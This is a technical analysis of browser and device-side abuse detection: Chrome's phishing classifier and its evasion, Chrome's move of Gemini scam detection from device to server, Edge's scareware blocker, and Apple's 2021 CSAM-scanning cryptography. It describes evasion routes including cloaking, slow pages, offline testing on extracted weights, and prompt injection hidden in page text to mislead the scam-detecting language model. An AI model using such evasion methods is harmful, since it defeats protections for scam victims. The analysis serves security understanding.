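In May 2020 they tested 300 sites. Chrome scored only 66% of them (about 198) and flagged 14% of those (about 28). The other 272 sites, 91% of the sample, would not have reached Google's servers by this route.

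The 14% may be wrong, however. Pourmohamad and colleagues also tested six versions of the model on 100 new sites each, and the false-negative rate for May 2020 was 96%, so the model flagged about 4%. They report 14% for the last model in that series. The two samples from 2020 may have differed, or the paper may have mistakenly included a later result in its account of the earlier test. If the classifier flagged 4% of the scored sites, only about 8 of the 300 would have reached the server. The paper also gives the improvement over the series as a rise from 0.02% to 0.14%, which must mean 2% to 14%, because a test of 100 sites can't produce a fraction of one percent.

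Recall on new phishing pages could be higher or lower than either figure, because PhishTank lists sites that somebody has already reported and the classifier is meant to catch unreported ones. The study also left out false positives, so it can't show whether Google could have lowered the threshold without flagging too many legitimate pages. Google appears to have tuned the classifier to flag very few pages. According to a comment in Chromium's code, browsers find a page on the classifier's safe list about 1,000 times as often as they send a report because of the local model.

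### Pages that Chrome never scored

About 102 of the 300 sites got no score at all. Pourmohamad and colleagues traced the reasons in the logs:

- In 37% of these cases, the model had not loaded.
- In 22%, Chrome failed to capture the page again or the page did not reload.
- In 11%, Chrome failed to extract the features of the page's structure.
- In 7%, the component that computes the score had not loaded.

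They could not determine the reason for the rest, about 23%.

The extraction failures matter most for security because a page's author can cause them. Chrome gave up if extracting the features took longer than 500 milliseconds. Pourmohamad and colleagues confirmed that a page with too many elements gets past the classifier this way, whatever its score would have been.

They also present the 34% of skipped sites as evidence that phishers already use such tricks, but their own breakdown doesn't support this. Extraction failures account for about 11 sites, less than 4% of the sample, and some of those pages may have been slow. Four times as many sites were skipped because the model or the scoring component failed to load, which a phisher doesn't control.

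When Chrome fails to score a page, it sends the server nothing, just as it does when it clears a page. The code of June 2026 still sends no report when extraction fails. Google could remove the incentive to build slow pages by having Chrome report every page that exceeds the time limit. But Google would then also receive the full addresses of slow harmless pages, and the study didn't measure how common those are.

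Better models tend to need a longer time limit, which would slow down browsing. Pourmohamad and colleagues reviewed 25 recent academic papers on phishing and found no detector that met all the requirements for a check inside the browser. Some needed data from outside the device, and others handled only one type of phishing. One took about 800 milliseconds on harmless sites and 3,000 on malicious ones.

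Chrome also deliberately skips pages in Incognito mode, pages on private networks, anything that isn't an ordinary web page, and sites that an employer's policy allows. It skips sites on Google's safe lists, apart from rare samples, so taking over a listed site helps a phisher here too. Chrome stops scoring pages once the device reaches its limit on sending reports.

### Whether a flag gets a site blocked for everyone

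A confirmed flag can also protect other people, because Google can add the site to its blocklist. To measure this, Pourmohamad and colleagues built harmless copies of phishing sites, put each on a new .com domain, and checked for seven days whether Google blocked it.

In May 2020, researchers tested 14 groups of 35 sites. They reported nine of the groups directly to Google, which blocked 310 of those 315 sites in desktop Chrome. For the other five groups, Google had to rely on what the browser sent, and it blocked 1 of 175 sites. Google's servers could therefore recognise these pages once they were reported. The experiment can't show whether the local classifier failed to flag the unreported sites or the servers rejected its flags, but the classifier's low recall makes the first explanation likely.

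Google agreed with the findings in February 2021 and said it was improving the classifier. A smaller test that July found the same problems. The final test, in April 2023, used seven groups of 35 sites and reported none of them.

| Type of site | Protection level | Blocked within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Login page, random address | Standard | 18 of 35 |
| Login page, address containing a brand name | Standard | 16 of 35 |
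| Login page, random address | Enhanced | 23 of 35 |
| Cloaked login page, random address | Standard | 1 of 35 |
| Cloaked login page, address containing a brand name | Enhanced | 3 of 35 |
| No login form at first | Standard | 0 of 35 |
| No login form at first | Enhanced | 0 of 35 |

Pourmohamad and colleagues report that 51% of uncloaked login sites were blocked within seven days, which matches the 18 of 35 in the first row. All three uncloaked login groups together give 57 of 105, or 54%, and the two under standard protection give 49%. Each of these figures is an improvement since 2020, but blocking was slow. Google blocked none of the sites in the first 30 minutes and 10% in the first hour, and the median delay was 110 minutes. According to Google, most sites that deliver attacks are gone within ten minutes, so most victims of such a site would not benefit from the blocklist entry. The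 test did not measure the warning that the first visitor may get when the server replies to the browser's report.

In the test, the classifier in the victim's browser made almost no difference against cloaked sites, which show harmless content to scanners, although it should be good at catching them because it examines the page the victim sees. This is probably because Google's servers visited the reported address themselves, got the harmless version and rejected the flag. If so, the server check removed the advantage of checking locally. Google could avoid this by relying more on the features the browser sends, but an attacker who controls a browser can fake those.

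### Which failures need the weights

Only some of these failures depend on having extracted the model.

| Failure | What the attacker needs | Where detection fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed text and page structure | The rules and their weights | Local check | All 100 pages evaded it (Liang and colleagues) |
| Changed pixels | The image model | Local check | All 135 pages evaded it (Miao and colleagues) |
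| A page too slow to score | Knowledge of the time limit | Before the local check | Confirmed in a test (Pourmohamad and colleagues) |
| Login form hidden at first | Nothing from the model | Probably the local check | 0 of 70 sites blocked (Pourmohamad and colleagues) |
| Cloaking | A way to recognise scanners | Probably the server check | 4 of 70 sites blocked (Pourmohamad and colleagues) |

Moving the models to Google's servers would stop attackers from testing pages on an extracted copy, but would not by itself help against cloaking or hidden login forms. Sites with hidden forms show the form only after the visitor scans a QR code or presses a button. Pourmohamad and colleagues included these sites because phishers had started to build them, not because anyone had discovered the technique by examining the model's weights.

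The measurements also suggest that extracting the classifier helped phishers little in 2020. If Chrome flagged 9% of phishing sites, an attacker with the weights could lower that to zero, but the other 91% already got through. Extraction becomes more useful to attackers as Google improves the classifier. If the local check had a recall of 80%, evading it would let through most phishing sites that would otherwise be caught.

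### Reports that do not depend on the local score

By June 2026 Google had partly removed this dependence for people who turn on Enhanced Protection. According to Chromium, certain events on a page, such as a request to send notifications, a keyboard lock or a phone vibration, can trigger a report regardless of the local models' results. Copying text to the clipboard or clicking on a credit-card field can also trigger one, subject to filters and random sampling. So can Google's live check of the address, even if the local models classify the page as harmless. For some reports, a language model also analyses the page's text.

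An attacker who has used the weights to lower his page's score must also avoid these triggers and keep the address from looking suspicious to Google. He can read most of the triggers in the public code, but he can't test offline how Google's servers rate his address.

The code also provides for a tiny random sample of reports from these users, regardless of score. A comment in the code gives the sampling rate as 1 in 100,000, but the program uses 1 in 1,000,000. At that rate, if 1 page in 10,000 were malicious, as in the worked example at the start, 100 billion page loads would yield about 100,000 sampled reports, about 10 of them for malicious pages.

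Users with standard protection have none of these extra triggers. The same file contains a switch that would limit the classifier to Enhanced Protection and another that would retire the model that uses text and page structure, but their settings are stored elsewhere. The figures from 2020 to 2023 therefore describe an arrangement that Google was already replacing. If Google turns on the first switch, users with standard protection will have no phishing classifier on the device and will depend on Google's lists.

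## Chrome's scam detection: a language model moved from device to server

The phishing classifier's score gives Google little information about what a page's author wants from a visitor. In May 2025 Google added a large language model that reads the page's text and summarises its purpose. The model ran on the user's device until October 2026, when Google replaced it with a larger one on its own servers. Attackers can no longer study the model offline, but Google now receives page text that used to stay on the device.

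### How the 2025 design worked

Google first aimed the model at tech support scams. The scammer's page claims that the visitor's computer has a serious problem, often by filling the screen with fake security alerts and disabling the keyboard and mouse. The scammer then sells the victim a useless service or talks them into giving remote access to the computer. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, describe how Chrome 137 handled such a page:

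1. The page does something typical of these scams, such as using the keyboard lock API, a browser function that lets a full-screen page capture keys like Escape.
2. Chrome gives the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a small version of Google's Gemini language model that runs on the device, and asks for signals such as the page's intent.
3. Chrome sends the model's answers to Safe Browsing.
4. Safe Browsing combines them with other information about the site. If it decides that the page is probably a scam, Chrome shows a warning.

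Chrome sent these signals only for people who had turned on Enhanced Protection. *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* (Ackerman and Li, 2025) reports that there were more than 1 billion of them. Everyone else benefited only when Google added a newly found site to its blocklist.

In Chromium's code from June 2026, the event itself made Chrome send a report to the server, regardless of the language model's output. An attacker who fooled Gemini Nano therefore changed only part of the evidence that Google received.

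### Why Google ran it on the device

Bawa and colleagues wanted to see threats when and how users see them. Many malicious sites are gone before Google's crawlers arrive, and others use cloaking, which hides the real page from crawlers. text/plain's *Cloaking, Detonation, and Client-side Phishing Detection* (2024) explains why cloaking fails on the user's device. Attackers recognise a security company's scanner by signs such as a virtual machine or a known IP range. A victim's computer has none of these signs, and the attacker has to show the victim the real page to steal anything.

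Both are good reasons to collect the page's text on the device, but neither requires the model to run there. Chrome could have collected the text and sent it to a larger model on a server from the start, which is roughly what it does now. Running the model locally gave users more privacy, because Google received a summary instead of the text. It also used the user's computer instead of Google's, so Google had to limit how much text the model read and how much of the graphics processor it used.

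### What outsiders could read

In *What does Gemini think about your brand?*, Petrovic (2025) examined the files of Chrome Dev, an early test version of the browser, about three months before the launch. The model's weights were in a 3 GB file on the user's machine. A separate configuration file contained the scam detection prompt, which asked the model to state in one sentence, without personal data, which brand the page represents and what its intent is. Chromium's code for handling the results also has fields for a brand and an intent, so the released version probably asked for much the same information.

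Anyone with these files could run the text of a planned scam page through the model and read the summary that Google would receive. Petrovic demonstrated this step with Gemma, an openly available Google model that he considers about as capable as Gemini Nano.

Petrovic also writes that a classifier on the device then decides whether the page is trustworthy. Google's account contradicts this, and the prompt he found includes no request for a verdict. In Chromium's code, the warning depends on the server's reply, which supports Google's account.

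An attacker could use such access to reword a page until its summary looked harmless, or hide instructions to the model in the text, which is called prompt injection. Bawa and colleagues named prompt injection as a potential exploit that they were working on with researchers. They also listed "timing bypass", which probably means showing the scam only after the model has read the page. Neither Google nor Petrovic reports a scammer using either technique.

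### The move in October 2026

Google announced the change on 20 October 2026 in Jasika Bawa's post *Our latest defenses against evolving web scams*. Help Net Security's *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* summarises the new design. A Gemini model on Google's servers reads the page's text and assesses the brand, the intent and how likely the page is to be a scam. Safe Browsing combines this assessment with the domain's reputation and other signals to reach a verdict. Google says Chrome sends the text only when a site shows "high-confidence scam indicators".

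| | May 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the language model runs | User's device | Google's servers |
| What Chrome sends from the page's text | Brand and a short summary of intent | The text itself |
| Scams covered | Tech support | Tech support, fake antivirus, fake browser updates |
| Who gives the verdict | Safe Browsing | Safe Browsing |
| What an attacker can study offline | The model and its prompt | The triggers in Chrome's public code |

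*Chrome Adds New Defences To Fight Online Scams* (ETV Bharat, 2026) gives the fullest account of why Google moved to a stronger model on its servers. Google considered the on-device version a success and wanted to offer scam detection to everyone with Enhanced Protection and to cover more kinds of scam. The aim of reaching everyone suggests that the on-device model had not reached all of these users. That is plausible, because many phones and older computers would struggle with a 3 GB model, and *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* (Bawa and Parakh, 2025) describes the original feature as desktop-only.

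Google does not cite extraction of the model as a reason for the move to servers. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, recalls that some users found the on-device model's large weights file on their computers and took it for malware, but he doesn't claim that this caused the move.

### The gate that remains

Google has not published what counts as a high-confidence scam indicator. The best public evidence is Chromium's code from June 2026, which predates the announcement and may have changed since.

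In that code, a scan could start in two ways. The first was an event on the page, such as entering full-screen mode, capturing the mouse pointer, or one of the events already mentioned. But according to a developer's earlier note, Chromium's *Remove unused local boolean value when inquiring on device model*, only a keyboard lock request or an instruction from Google's servers started the language model at the time.

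Second, when Chrome checks a page's address, the server's answer can include an order to scan the page. The order still applies if Google attached it to an earlier address that redirected the user to the page. It also overrides the classifier's safe list, which would otherwise prevent the scan. A comment in the code describes this as getting a "second opinion". The order includes the numbers of the rules that triggered it, so Google can probably change the rules without updating the browser.

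The gate is therefore only partly local, and an attacker can test his page offline only against the events.

Avoiding the events also weakens a tech support scam. The scam works by making the victim feel trapped, and a page that doesn't lock the keyboard is easier to close. Fake antivirus and fake update pages rely less on trapping the victim. Google would probably miss many of them if it relied on the keyboard lock alone, so the new coverage presumably depends on other indicators.

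The code also makes Chrome skip the language model when a page has fewer than 5 bytes of text. A page that displays its message as a picture would give the model little or no text, although the report can also include a numerical summary of the page's appearance.

### What changed for an attacker

Attackers can no longer test scam wording against the model in private. With Gemini Nano, an attacker could try a thousand wordings on his own computer without Google knowing. Now he has to put a page online and open it in a browser with Enhanced Protection to learn anything about the model, and the warning he sees also reflects the domain's reputation and other signals.

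Prompt injection remains possible because the server's model still reads text written by the attacker. Attackers can also test their attacks on an openly available model, hoping that those that work will also work on Google's. Google can now correct the model or its prompt for all users without waiting for devices to download an update.

A stronger model still can't catch scam pages that never get through the gate. Google could let more pages through, but it would then read the text of more harmless ones.

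Taking the text from the victim's browser still defeats cloaking if Safe Browsing relies on that text without also having to observe the scam directly. It apparently required direct observation in the 2023 phishing tests.

### A second, softer warning

Until October 2026, Safe Browsing warned about websites with a red page that filled the window. Google now uses two warning levels for people with Enhanced Protection. It defines a "dangerous" site as one with a high-confidence verdict and a high risk of harm, and a "suspicious" site as one with a lower-confidence verdict and a possible risk of harm (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*). Dangerous sites still get the red page. Suspicious sites get a pop-up over a darkened page, with an option to mark the site as safe, according to Infobae's *Google lanza en Chrome alerta que distingue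 sitios “sospechosos”* (2026). Google had introduced the same two levels for downloaded files in 2024.

Google had been preparing the change for months. In May 2026, Chrome Story's *Chromium Tests Flag to Warn Users on Suspicious Sites* (2026) reported a switch for it in Chromium's code, off by default and meant only for desktop computers.

Bawa writes that the softer design lets Google "safely expand our coverage". A simple model shows why. Let $p$ be the probability that a page is a scam, $L$ the harm of letting a visitor fall for it, and $c$ the cost of a wrong warning. If a warning always stops the visitor, Chrome should show it when

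$$pL > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{c+L}.$$

If wrongly blocking a harmless page is as bad as letting one scam through, Chrome should show the red page when the probability of a scam is above 50%. Suppose a pop-up does a tenth as much harm when it is wrong, because people can easily dismiss it, but protects only half of the people who would otherwise be scammed. Chrome should then show the pop-up above about 17% and switch to the red page above about 64%. Google could then warn about many pages between about 17% and 50% that it previously had to leave alone.

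The lower threshold also produces more false positives. Among pages at the 17% threshold, Chrome interrupts five visitors to harmless pages for every visitor to a scam, or ten for each victim it stops. If people get used to false warnings, a smaller share of victims will heed the real ones, and the threshold should rise again. A scammer who already has the victim on the phone can also talk them through dismissing the warning. Google has published no figures on how often either happens.

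Mistakes also harm owners of legitimate sites. Rijo notes that Google has not published the thresholds, the "deceptive patterns" that lead to a suspicious verdict, or the number of extra warnings it expects. Nor has it explained how a site owner would learn of such a verdict or get it reviewed. He suggests that advertising pages with countdown timers, or download buttons that imitate system messages, could resemble scams closely enough to be at risk.

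### "Ten times safer"

Google says people with Enhanced Protection are ten times safer from phishing, social engineering, notification abuse and other scams than people with Standard Protection. According to Help Net Security, the figure compares the average number of safety warnings users see in each mode. It doesn't measure how many people lost money or passwords, or how many of the warnings were correct.

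For phishing alone, a tenfold increase in correct warnings is almost certainly impossible. If Standard Protection blocks 63–68% of phishing attempts, as estimated earlier, a mode that blocked every attempt would show only about 1.5 or 1.6 times as many correct phishing warnings. Most of the difference must come from elsewhere, perhaps from scams that Standard Protection hardly covers, such as abusive notifications. Some may also come from false positives, or from differences in how the two groups browse, since people choose the mode themselves.

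Suspicious-site pop-ups, which only people with Enhanced Protection see, will also raise the ratio whether or not the sites are harmful. In May 2025 Bawa and Parakh gave the advantage as "twice as safe" but did not explain how Google had calculated it, so the rise from two to ten may partly reflect a different calculation. A better test would expose both modes to the same sample of new scams and harmless pages and count each mode's errors.

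### What the move costs in privacy

Before the move, Google received a brand name and a sentence about the page's intent. It now receives the text of the page whenever the gate opens. If the gate opens on a harmless page, that text may include the user's name, messages or account details. Sending the text of a scam page matters little, because the scammer wrote it.

Google says it never logs or stores the text or uses it to train models. Gangwar reports these assurances but calls the new protection "more intrusive" and expects the server model to worry some users. Outsiders can't easily check Google's assurances. Chrome's real-time address checks under Standard Protection also rely on trust, but there a separate company hides the user's IP address from Google. In the published code, the scam detector's reports have no comparable protection and can include a token that appears to identify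 a signed-in user's Google account.

Google extended the same approach to copied text. In a ClickFix scam, a page tells visitors to fix a fake problem by copying a command and running it on their computer. The copied command often differs from the one shown, and it can install malware without going through the browser's download checks. When someone with Enhanced Protection copies a suspicious command, Chrome removes personal information from it and sends the rest to Safe Browsing. The June 2026 code already ignored copied text that was too short or too long. People also copy passwords and private messages, so they depend on Chrome to recognise commands correctly and remove any personal information.

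The people affected have chosen Enhanced Protection, which Google (2020) described at launch as based on "sharing real-time data with Google Safe Browsing." But people who turned it on in 2020 agreed to a system that did not yet send page text to a language model or inspect copied commands.

### Microsoft Edge keeps the decision on the device

Microsoft took a different approach to the same scams with the scareware blocker in its Edge browser, released as a preview in early 2025. An image model on the device compares full-screen pages with examples of known scams, and Microsoft said it did not send the images to its servers. If the model finds a match, Edge leaves full-screen mode, stops loud audio and shows a warning that the user can override. The user can also report the page to Microsoft, which can then block it for others.

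Edge's local check gives the verdict itself, so the warning doesn't have to wait for a server and the page stays private. No second check removes the local model's false positives, which is probably why Edge lets the user continue past the warning. An attacker who extracts the model can also learn offline whether Edge would warn about their page, whereas Chrome's verdict depends on information that only Google has.

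## Apple's 2021 photo-scanning design and its second hash

Anyone who extracts Chrome's local check can see what it flags. In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would have hidden this. It was meant to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the photos that people upload to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Each iPhone would compare those photos with a list of hashes, but cryptography would hide both the list and the result from the phone. It would also keep Apple from seeing any matching photo until an account had about 30 of them. Apple's servers would then check those photos with another hash before Apple's staff looked at them. Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022 without having switched the system on.

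*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) sets out the cryptography. Apple (2021) described the rest of the design in a threat model, released on 13 August according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). By then the plan had drawn a week of criticism.

### From the photo to the list

The check begins when the phone uploads a photo to iCloud Photos. The phone doesn't hash photos that stay on the device, and it hashes nothing if the user has switched off iCloud Photos.

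The phone computes the photo's NeuralHash, a 96-bit perceptual hash. A neural network turns the picture into a row of numbers, a fixed matrix mixes these into 96 new numbers, and each bit records whether one of them is negative. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) explains that any such hash misses near-copies of a listed picture if it is too strict and matches unrelated pictures if it is too loose.

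NeuralHash recognises only copies of pictures already on the list. Apple did not train it on CSAM, and it can't identify what a new picture shows.

Apple could not build the list itself because, according to Apple, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally possess such images. NCMEC and similar organisations abroad would compute the hashes and send only those to Apple. Apple would keep a hash only if at least two organisations under different governments had submitted it, so that no single government could add, say, a political cartoon. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* objects that two governments could agree to add each other's entries.

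Apple then "blinds" each hash by multiplying it by a secret number, and stores the result in a table row determined by the original hash. Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* gives a simplified example in which the row is the hash's last digit, so a phone with a photo whose hash ends in 4 looks in row 4. Apple fills the unused rows with random values, because otherwise the phone's owner could see from an empty row that no listed picture has a hash ending in that digit. The real table has two possible rows for each hash and leaves out the few hashes that fit in neither. The system misses copies of those pictures until Apple rebuilds the table.

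### Private set intersection in small numbers

Private set intersection (PSI) is a protocol that finds the items two parties have in common without revealing the rest. According to Bellare's *Alternative Security Proof of Apple PSI System*, the aim is for Apple to learn only which of a user's photo hashes are on the list, and for the user to learn nothing about the list.

Ordinary numbers show how this can work. Suppose Apple's secret number is 7 and a listed picture has the hash 20.

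1. Apple stores 7 × 20 = 140 in the table. It also sends every phone the product of 7 and a public starting number, here 1, which is 7.
2. A phone finds 140 in the row for one of its photos. It picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and computes S = 3 × 140 + 5 × 7 = 455. It encrypts some data about the photo with a key made from S.
3. The phone also computes Q = 3 × (the photo's hash) + 5 × 1. It sends Apple the encrypted data and Q, but not S.
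4. Apple multiplies Q by 7. If the photo's hash is 20, then Q is 65 and the product is 455, which is S, so Apple can decrypt the data. If the photo's hash is 33, then Q is 104 and the product is 728, which gives Apple the wrong key.

In the notation of Bhowmick and colleagues, $\alpha$ is Apple's secret, $G$ the public starting value, $L = \alpha G$, $P$ the table entry, $H(y)$ the photo's hash, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ the phone's random numbers:

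$$Q = \beta H(y) + \gamma G, \qquad S = \beta P + \gamma L.$$

If the photo is on the list, then $P = \alpha H(y)$, so $\alpha Q = \beta \alpha H(y) + \gamma \alpha G = \beta P + \gamma L = S$.

The phone does the same work whether or not the photo matches, and without $\alpha$ it can't tell whether the table entry belongs to the photo's hash. It picks new random numbers for every photo. If the photo doesn't match, Q and S are unrelated random values, so Apple learns nothing about the photo from Q.

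The toy version isn't secure because the phone's owner can read the 7. The real protocol replaces the numbers with points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a secret number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover that number from the result. According to Educated Guesswork, a quantum computer could probably do it, which would expose the list and perhaps the contents of every upload.

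An attacker who extracts the local check from his own phone can recover NeuralHash and compute the hash of any picture offline, but he can't read the list or test whether a picture is on it. Hiding the list does not prevent evasion. Educated Guesswork points out that someone could alter a picture just enough to change its hash without knowing whether the original was listed. But to forge a match, an attacker needs a hash that is on the list, and he would have to get it from somewhere other than the phone.

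The attacker also has no easy way to test whether a photo matches. Bhowmick and colleagues require that nothing Apple sends to the phone depend on the matching result, because a user could otherwise upload test photos and watch for a change. The only visible result would be a disabled account, which comes only after more than 30 matches and a human review.

### Why one match shows Apple nothing

The phone uploads each photo with a "safety voucher", which contains the encrypted data from the example. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary*, this data includes the photo's NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy.

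The phone encrypts these contents twice. Apple can remove the outer layer, which is the one in the example, only if the photo matches. The inner layer uses a key that the phone creates for the whole account and never sends. Instead, each voucher carries one share of that key under the outer layer.

The phone makes the shares with a method called Shamir secret sharing. Suppose the key is 42 and Apple needs two shares. The phone chooses a random straight line that passes through 42 at $x = 0$, such as $42 + 5x$, and puts one point from the line into each voucher, for example (1, 47) or (2, 52). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can have any value at $x = 0$. For a higher threshold, the phone uses a curve that takes more points to determine.

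Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes the result as a threshold version of PSI, which reveals the intersection only if it is large enough. In the protocol paper, the number of matches must exceed the threshold, so a threshold of 30 would require 31 shares. Press reports differ on whether 30 matches were enough or more than 30 were needed.

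Each share depends on a random identifier that the phone gives the photo, so a photo sent twice under the same identifier counts once. Two separate photos with the same hash have different identifiers, so both count.

### Synthetic vouchers

Secret sharing hides the photos but not the number of matches. Apple could count the vouchers whose outer layer it can remove, and an account with 12 matches would stand out. To prevent this, the phone replaces some vouchers with synthetic ones, which always look like matches but contain a useless share. Below the threshold, Apple can't tell synthetic vouchers from real matches.

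Above the threshold, Apple has to separate genuine vouchers from synthetic ones, because the worthless shares in the synthetic vouchers would spoil the calculation of the key. Each genuine voucher also contains a point on a set of hidden curves, while a synthetic one contains random numbers. With enough genuine points, Apple can find the ones that fit together.

Apple claims that its servers learn nothing about an account's photos below the threshold. The servers can't learn what the photos show, but they can learn a little about how many match. Educated Guesswork notes that an account can't have more matches than vouchers that look like matches, and that Apple could estimate the true number if it knew how often phones produce synthetic vouchers. Suppose each account produced 30 synthetic vouchers on average. An account with no matches would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of reaching 50,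 so a count of 50 would look suspicious. But if 1 account in 10,000 held 20 listed pictures, about ten innocent accounts would reach 50 for each account with listed pictures that did. A count of 50 would therefore be weak evidence, and Apple couldn't look at the photos to check.

Sarah Jamie Lewis's *Obfuscated Apples*, published by Open Privacy, argues that this kind of disguise can fail even if the cryptography is sound, and adds that Apple sets the parameters. Her *Revisiting First Impressions*, also from Open Privacy, notes that Apple had still said very little about how it would choose the number of synthetic vouchers.

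| Who | Up to the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| User's phone | Nothing about matches | Nothing about matches |
| Apple's servers | Which vouchers are either matches or synthetic | The number of matches and a low-resolution copy of each |
| Apple's reviewers | Nothing | The copies that the second hash confirms |
| Child safety organisation | Nothing | A report, if the reviewers confirm CSAM |

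Bhowmick and colleagues prove that the phone's owner learns only the size of the list and that Apple learns only what the protocol specifies. Bellare gives a separate proof for the core of the protocol. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, Pinkas writes that he evaluated the proofs and calls the techniques well established.

These proofs cover privacy but not the accuracy of the count. The owner of a modified phone could leave photos out of the check or send vouchers for invented matches. Bhowmick and colleagues accept the omissions because no protocol can force a phone to submit everything. They leave invented matches to safeguards outside the cryptography, presumably the second hash and the reviewers.

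### What the second hash was for

When an account passes the threshold, Apple decrypts the low-resolution copies of the matching photos. Its servers then run a second perceptual hash on those copies and compare the results with the known CSAM images. If the second hash confirms the match, Apple's reviewers see the copies.

The only purpose Apple gave for this step was to reject harmless images that someone had "adversarially perturbed to cause false NeuralHash matches". The second hash would probably also remove some accidental matches, but Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure, discussed below, doesn't depend on it.

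The threat model describes the second hash as "independent" but not as secret. The evidence for secrecy comes from Motherboard's *Apple defends its anti-child abuse imagery tech after claims of hash collisions*, published after researchers had released what they said was NeuralHash and someone had produced two different images with the same hash. Apple told Motherboard that NeuralHash was not supposed to be secret and that a second algorithm on its servers would check the results. "Non-public" is Motherboard's paraphrase of Apple's description of that algorithm. Apple therefore seems to have said that the second hash was not public, but neither document includes a promise to keep it that way.

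Educated Guesswork argues that the second hash function had to be secret. Being independent of the first function is not enough, because an attacker who had both functions might be able to create an image that matches both. If the second function leaked, Apple could replace it without updating any phones.

Apple could not have kept the secret entirely to itself, however. Because it didn't have the original images, the child safety organisations would have had to send it either low-resolution copies or the second hashes of those copies. A low-resolution copy of CSAM is presumably still illegal to hold, so the organisations would probably have run the second hash themselves, and at least two outside bodies would then have had a copy of the hash function.

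Apple published no error rate for the second hash and no test of whether its errors were independent of NeuralHash's. Both are perceptual hashes, so two different pictures that look alike could produce a false match in both. Apple didn't say how many of an account's matches the second hash had to confirm. If reviewers saw the account after a single confirmation, the second hash would be a weaker filter than if it had to confirm all 30 matches.

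The second hash also can't correct the list. If a harmless picture got onto it, an unaltered copy would match under both hashes. Apple relied on people to catch this. Its reviewers would see the low-resolution copies and decide whether they showed CSAM, without comparing them with the originals. If the pictures were CSAM, Apple would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with law enforcement, and the user could appeal. If they were harmless, the reviewers would refer the case to Apple's engineers and file no report. A government that wanted to find the owners of a political picture would therefore have to get it onto two organisations' lists and then force Apple's reviewers to cooperate. The servers could also have used a different list for each country in the server check, as Educated Guesswork notes, and users couldn't have detected this from their phones.

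### Thirty matches and one in a trillion

Apple compared 100 million photos that were not CSAM with the NCMEC hashes and found 3 false matches. It also tested about 500,000 images of adult pornography and found no false matches. For its calculations it assumed a higher rate of 1 false match per million photos. Apple describes this margin as two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is about 33 times the measured one, or one and a half orders. Apple then chose a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below 1 in a trillion.

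If false matches occur independently, their number in a library of $N$ photos follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = N p$, where $p$ is the rate per photo. The chance of at least 30 is

$$P(X \ge 30) = \sum_{k=30}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

At $p = 10^{-6}$, this gives:

| Photos in the account | Expected false matches | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 1 in 3 × 10⁶² |
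| 1 million | 1 | about 1 in 7 × 10³² |
| 5.8 million | 5.8 | about 1 in a trillion |
| 10 million | 10 | about 1 in 4 million |

A threshold of 30 therefore meets the target for libraries of up to about 5.8 million photos. If Apple needed 31 matches, the limit is about 6.2 million. Educated Guesswork notes that anyone can work out the library size Apple assumed from the published numbers, but does not calculate it. If Apple chose the lowest threshold that met the target, and 30 matches were enough, it assumed a library of between 5.4 and 5.8 million photos. Apple says it deliberately assumed a library larger than any real one.

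For ordinary users the threshold is far higher than the target requires. A threshold of eight matches would meet the target for a library of 100,000 photos, and 15 would meet it for a library of a million. The higher threshold lowers recall, because Apple would never see the photos of someone with 20 known CSAM images. Even 40 images might not reach the threshold. If NeuralHash recognised 70% of them after edits and recompression, the account would have 28 matches on average and would usually stay below the threshold.

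Lewis finds the tests too small. WhatsApp users were uploading 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017, and she assumes that iCloud's volume is of a similar order. At Apple's measured rate, that many photos would produce 135 false matches a day, spread over so many accounts that no account would come near 30. She also objects that Apple didn't disclose what the test photos showed or how long the list was. A list ten times as long would produce roughly ten times as many false matches.

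The pornography test is the weaker of the two. Finding no false matches in 500,000 images is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 6 in a million, which is worse than the worst case Apple assumed. Even at that rate, the threshold still meets the target for libraries of up to about 960,000 photos.

The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Lewis ran NeuralHash on about 200,000 images, according to wiert.me's *Some links related to Apple's NeuralHash algorithm* (2021). She found no unrelated pictures with the same hash, but some sets of burst photos, taken in quick succession, did share one. If one photo in such a set matches the list by accident, they all do, and each counts separately.

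In an extreme case, a library of 100,000 photos would consist entirely of bursts of ten, with one hash per burst. Three accidental burst matches would then reach the threshold of 30. At a rate of 1 in a million per burst, the chance of that is about 1 in 6 million, and at the rate Apple measured it is about 4.5 in a trillion. Real libraries contain far fewer bursts, so the chance for most people is much lower, but it can't be calculated from Apple's formula. The second hash might not help much, because ten nearly identical photos are likely to get the same result from it.

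The formula also does not account for deliberate attacks. According to Educated Guesswork, Apple's procedure is reasonable for accidental matches but useless once an attacker can create harmless images with listed hashes. The attacker could reach the threshold by getting enough of these images into the victim's library. Only the second hash and the reviewers would then protect against a false report.

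### Delay, cancellation and the lawsuits

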